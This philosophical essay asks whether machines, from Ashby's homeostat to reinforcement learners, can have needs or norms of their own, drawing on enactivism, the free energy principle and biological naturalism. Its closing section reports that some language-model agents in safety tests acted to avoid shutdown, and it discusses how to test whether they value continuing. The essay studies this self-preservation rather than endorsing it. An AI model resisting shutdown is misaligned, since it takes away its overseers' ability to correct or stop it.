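The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that no program could fully capture an organism, because of how organisms make their own parts. An efficient cause, in Aristotle's terms, is whatever brings a thing about, and in a cell's chemistry enzymes have this role. Rosen held that an organism is closed to efficient causation, meaning that it produces every such cause that its own upkeep requires. In a simplified form of his notation,

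*f*(*a*) = *b*, Φ(*b*) = *f*, *b*(*f*) = Φ

Here *f* is the metabolism, which turns raw materials *a* into products *b*. Metabolism wears out, so a repair process Φ uses the products to rebuild it. Repair wears out too. Rosen avoided an endless series of repairers by having the products make new Φ from *f*. Only the raw materials come from outside. Specifying *f* requires Φ, specifying Φ requires *b*, and specifying *b* requires *f*. Rosen thought that a program could not reproduce this circle because it has to build things up step by step.

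In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart answered him in *A Computable Expression of Closure to Efficient Causation*. They used the lambda calculus, a mathematical language in which functions can take any function as input, including themselves. Circular definitions are ordinary in this language, and programmers use them every day. The three expressed closure in the lambda calculus and concluded that a computer could in principle simulate it.

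A much cruder program shows why the circle is no obstacle. It has three functions that ignore their inputs: *f* always returns *b*, *b* always returns Φ, and Φ always returns *f*. All three equations above are then true, and any computer can run the program.

Nobody would call it alive, though. When *f* returns *b*, it passes on something that was already in the computer's memory and would have stayed there anyway. A cell, by contrast, has to build its enzymes, and they decay. The equations can therefore hold even when nothing is being produced, so a computer can satisfy them without maintaining itself. Mossio and his co-authors suggested that closure may not capture everything about living things, and that a fuller definition might be harder to compute.

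Bishop and Nasuto nevertheless treat it as a mathematical result that life can't be reduced to mechanism. They rely on Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie, who argued that closure is all or nothing. They infer that gradually adding parts can't turn a mechanism into a closed system, and compare the attempt to stacking bricks to reach the Moon. The inference fails because adding one last part can produce an all-or-nothing property. For example, a chain is either a loop or not, and fastening the clasp makes it one. Presumably something similar happened when the first cells arose from nonliving chemistry.

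They also define a mechanism as a system whose organisation comes from outside. By that definition, a self-producing machine isn't a mechanism, even if engineers assembled it. So the proof, if sound, restricts what we may call such a machine but doesn't rule out building one.

### Goals, hardware and small worlds

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, accepts that programs can imitate self-production but denies that this would make them agents. He argues that organisms have goals of their own because they make themselves, while people give algorithms their goals. He adds that organisms have no separation between hardware and software like the one in computers. Organisms also live in a "large world" where most problems are ill-defined, while an algorithm's world contains only what its code and data define.

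Jaeger's second contrast is easiest to see in a cell's genes. DNA specifies the enzymes that read it, but those enzymes also have to fold into shape, which depends on conditions throughout the cell and not on a further instruction. By contrast, one can move a program to another computer without changing either, but only because engineers choose to keep the two separate for convenience. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has described analogue hardware whose learned settings would work only on the particular chip that learned them. Such a chip would nearly remove the separation between program and hardware, but it wouldn't build or repair itself. The second contrast therefore matters mainly because it accompanies the first.

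The contrast between large and small worlds looked stronger in 2023, when Jaeger wrote that algorithms could reason, solve problems and learn, but had made little progress with common sense, ambiguity or new ways of representing knowledge. Language models now routinely handle ambiguous requests, often well. He could reply that the models still work within a fixed frame, but a gut bacterium also senses its surroundings through a fixed, narrow set of signals, with only about five kinds of receptor for steering its swimming.

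Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that the problem of finding what is relevant never arises for an algorithm, because nothing is good or bad for it. They describe an organism's way of finding what is relevant as a contest among strategies, much like natural selection, and deny that any algorithm could capture it completely. Computers do run contests of this kind, though only among possibilities that a programmer's encoding allows. Even if no algorithm could capture the whole process, it wouldn't follow that an artificial system has no needs, since a bacterium has needs without being a complete model of another bacterium.

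On goals, Jaeger says that an algorithm, like a lawnmower, always acts on behalf of somebody else. But a goal that came from outside can still belong to the one who has it. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, and a sheepdog that herds seems to want to. A better version of his argument is that a sheepdog still has to eat when no shepherd wants it, whereas a lawnmower that nobody wants has nothing left to do. Engineers who want to give a machine norms of its own therefore have to build one that still has something to do when it serves nobody else's purpose.

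### Machines with something to lose

Ashby built the first well-known machine of this sort in 1948. His homeostat consisted of four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay within a certain range. When a needle left that range, its unit kept switching settings until all four units were stable. The machine could recover from changes Ashby hadn't prepared it for, such as reversed connections.

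In 2000 Di Paolo applied the same principle to simulated robots. Each had two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network. If an artificial neuron became too active or too inactive, its connections changed until its activity returned to the permitted range. Over many generations, Di Paolo selected robots that both approached lights and kept their neurons in range. He then swapped the left and right sensors. The robots now turned away from lights, which pushed neurons out of range, so connections began to change. After a long time some robots approached lights again, although none of their ancestors had experienced the swap.

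The recovery is impressive, but it doesn't give the robot a stake in finding lights. When a neuron goes outside its range, its connections change, and nothing worse happens to it. Keeping its neurons in range also led the robot back to the light only because Di Paolo had selected robots in which the two went together. A robot selected differently might have kept its neurons in range by sitting still in the dark.

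Building a robot that produces its own body has proved difficult, so Di Paolo later proposed that engineers aim for self-sustaining habits instead. Egbert and Barandiaran modeled this in 2014 with a simulated robot that records how its sensing and moving change from moment to moment. When the robot is in a similar situation again, those records push it to move as it did before. Each record weakens with time and strengthens when the robot returns to a similar state, so only patterns the robot repeats last. After the experimenters had steered a robot through a pattern for a while, it continued the pattern by itself.

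The habit in this model exists because the robot keeps performing it, but the records fade only because the program lowers a number at each step, much as a rule switches off squares in the Game of Life. It is also hard to say that the robot benefits when the habit survives, since a robot that circles a lamp forever has a durable habit but gets nothing from it.

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observed that people who define intelligence as achieving goals seldom ask whose goals these are. They proposed building robots from soft materials, with sensors spread through a skin that could tear, so that a robot would have to look after its body. A damage signal would then be about something that was really happening to the robot. Man and Damasio thought such machines might have an equivalent of feelings.

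Three years later, with Hartmut Neven, they tested part of the idea in software. They trained a neural network to sort pictures of handwritten digits or clothes, and its inputs could raise or lower its own learning rate. Classifying the pictures correctly helped the network regulate itself. They then kept changing which labels went with which pictures, so the network had to unlearn earlier associations. The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

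This comes closer to self-maintenance than the light-seeking robots did, because a mistake can damage the ability that produced it. But a bacterium falls apart if it stops renewing itself, whereas a network whose learning rate falls to zero stays as it is and may go on sorting pictures for years. The experiment shows that vulnerability can be useful to a learner, which may matter to engineers, but the network's usefulness benefits them rather than the network.

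Giving a robot soft skin that tears would make real damage possible, but the robot would not be producing itself unless it also healed. An enactivist would find it much harder to dismiss a machine that grew its own skin from materials it had gathered, and such a machine might use a computer to grow it.

### Free energy

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, offers a mathematical description of systems that keep themselves going. It starts from the fact that an organism stays within a small part of the range of states it could be in. A fish, for instance, is nearly always in water. Suppose that the probability of its sensing water is 0.99 and the probability of its sensing air is 0.01. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), which is about 0.01 for water and 4.6 for air. Free energy is a quantity that is never less than surprise:

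*F* = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *s* is whatever outside the organism causes its sensations, and *q*(*s*) is the organism's estimate of it. *D* measures how far this estimate is from the best one available, and is zero when they match. An organism can therefore reduce its free energy by improving its estimate or by acting so that it senses what it expects to sense. The second method is part of what Friston calls active inference.

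*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) proposes using this mathematics to design artificial agents with needs and goals of their own. It concedes that the same equations can describe two pendulums that swing into step, which nobody thinks have goals. It therefore distinguishes mere active inference from an adaptive kind, in which a system chooses actions based on the free energy it can expect in future. Its example is a simulated bacterium, built by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, that learned to swim towards food in this way.

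Other enactivists object that the principle describes systems that keep returning to the same steady pattern, while organisms change permanently. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and someone who learns to swim doesn't return to her earlier state. In a more technical objection, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that the mathematics requires a system and its surroundings to influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent is supposed to be the one regulating that relation. *The Problem of Meaning* replies that some systems keep forming and dissolving temporary patterns without ever settling, and that the principle might cover these too. It acknowledges that no models of this were yet known.

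Time may settle the dispute over whether the equations fit living things, but even a perfect fit wouldn't turn probability into a norm. A man who has been ill for thirty years is very likely to be in pain tomorrow, so a day without pain would be surprising but good. A modeller can avoid this result by letting *p* describe the states the organism prefers or would thrive in, but this puts the norm into the model before any free energy is calculated. In simulations, a programmer usually specifies the preferences.

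*The Problem of Meaning* partly agrees, since it takes its account of meaning from enactivism and only the formal tools from Friston's principle. This division is reasonable, and it also means that a program doesn't acquire needs by minimising free energy.

### How much like life?

Seth, a neuroscientist, is the best-known current defender of the view that being alive matters, although he writes about consciousness, not meaning. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues against assuming that computation is enough for consciousness, which he thinks depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on its present course but doesn't rule it out, and he finds it more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) again says that consciousness is more likely a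 property of life than of computation.

His reasons overlap with Jaeger's. *Only what is alive can be conscious* quotes a passage in which he says that brains have no sharp division between "mindware" and "wetware", and that even a single neuron maintains itself. This gives a computational functionalist reason for caution, since a program that reproduces the firing of neurons leaves out most of what neurons do. But it doesn't show that what the program leaves out matters, since the program also leaves out a neuron's weight and colour, which presumably don't.

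*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) criticizes biological naturalists in general for not always specifying which property computers lack or why it matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Godfrey-Smith (2025), a sympathetic commentator, favors a biological view in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, but without Seth's ambitious claims for prediction as the brain's main activity. A reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* notes that several of Seth's arguments count against computational functionalism without supporting a biological view.

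Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru try to identify the missing property. According to Chandaria and colleagues, they think consciousness may require a biological style of computing. This would mix discrete events with continuous change and have no separate levels, and its use of energy would shape what it computes. Hardware that isn't biological could in principle work this way. Their proposal keeps computation but gives up the idea that any machine running the right program would be conscious. The energy requirement seems the most relevant to norms, but a chip could be very sensitive to its power supply without doing anything to maintain it.

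Ron Chrisley argued in 2026 that both sides had been asking too narrow a question. According to Bishop and Nasuto, he grants for the sake of argument that computation isn't sufficient for consciousness, but argues that it could still be a necessary part of some larger condition that is. For example, a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, since winning also takes skill, a good pit crew and some luck. But when a team wins with a McLaren, the car is an essential part of how it won, even though another team could win with a Ferrari. Chrisley therefore distinguishes AI that would be conscious solely because of its program from AI whose program would be essential to its consciousness but not sufficient for it.

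Bishop and Nasuto reply that the second possibility doesn't harm their argument. In their view, physical processes cause everything that happens, and "computation" is only a label for some of them, just as the physical car, not the word "McLaren", wins the race. But Chrisley was talking about the processes, not the label. If a computation is a pattern of causes in a machine, as Ma and Kanai hold, then removing it changes what happens. The reply works only for someone who already accepts that computation depends on an observer.

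The same reasoning applies to needs. An animal that couldn't use its brain would soon starve, so if brains compute, computation is essential to keeping animals alive. An artificial cell might contain a molecular computer that controlled which parts it made and when. The cell would have needs because it had to keep rebuilding itself, and it would meet them partly by computing. Such a cell seems to be the kind of artificial system most likely to satisfy an enactivist. It would give computational functionalists only part of what they want, because a laptop running the same program wouldn't have the cell's needs.

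### Rewards and shutdown

A functionalist who wants to get norms from computation alone will probably look to reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what would make a state of such a system represent something as good or bad. This quality of being good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, is usually called valence.

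The reward itself is a poor candidate for a norm of the system's own. If a system's task never ends and the programmer adds 10 to every reward, the system will behave exactly as before, because the value of every option rises by the same amount. A reward of −3 is now 7, so the negative number didn't mean that anything was bad.

The prediction error is less arbitrary. It is the difference between how well things turned out and how well the system expected them to turn out:

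δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward, *V* is the total future reward that the system expects from a state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If every reward goes up by 10, every *V* goes up by 10/(1 − γ) once the system has adjusted, and δ stays the same. So the sign of δ, the prediction error, doesn't depend on where the programmer set zero on the reward scale. But a positive prediction error means only that an outcome was better than expected, and such an outcome can still be bad, as when a prisoner expects ten lashes and receives nine.

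Now suppose the task can end, and the system gets nothing after it stops. It will learn to keep going as long as it can if every reward is positive, and to stop as soon as it can if every reward is negative. Adding 10 to each reward may therefore turn a system that hurries to stop into one that avoids stopping. Whether rewards are above or below zero didn't matter before, but it matters now because the system gets zero once it stops. A follower of Jonas might welcome this, although the result is about programs, and the programmer still chose the rewards.

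In safety tests, some language-model agents have acted to avoid being shut down. A functionalist can take this as early evidence that they have a stake in continuing to run. The agents treat continuing as better than ending and act accordingly, which is also how we recognise that an animal wants to live. An enactivist will say that the agents learned this behaviour from human writing, in which people and fictional robots plead for their lives, or that they have to keep running to finish their tasks. The agents do nothing to produce or repair the machines they run on.

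One could test part of this by assuring the agent that a copy will finish the task. If it then stops resisting shutdown, its continuation mattered only as a means. If it keeps resisting, it treats continuation as a goal, but its training may have installed that goal, so we still wouldn't know whether shutdown would be bad for it. Enactivists face a similar difficulty with a bacterium, which would swim the same way whether or not anything mattered to it. They hold that things do matter to the bacterium because it makes itself, and they would have to say the same about a machine that made itself, even one that let people switch it off without protest.
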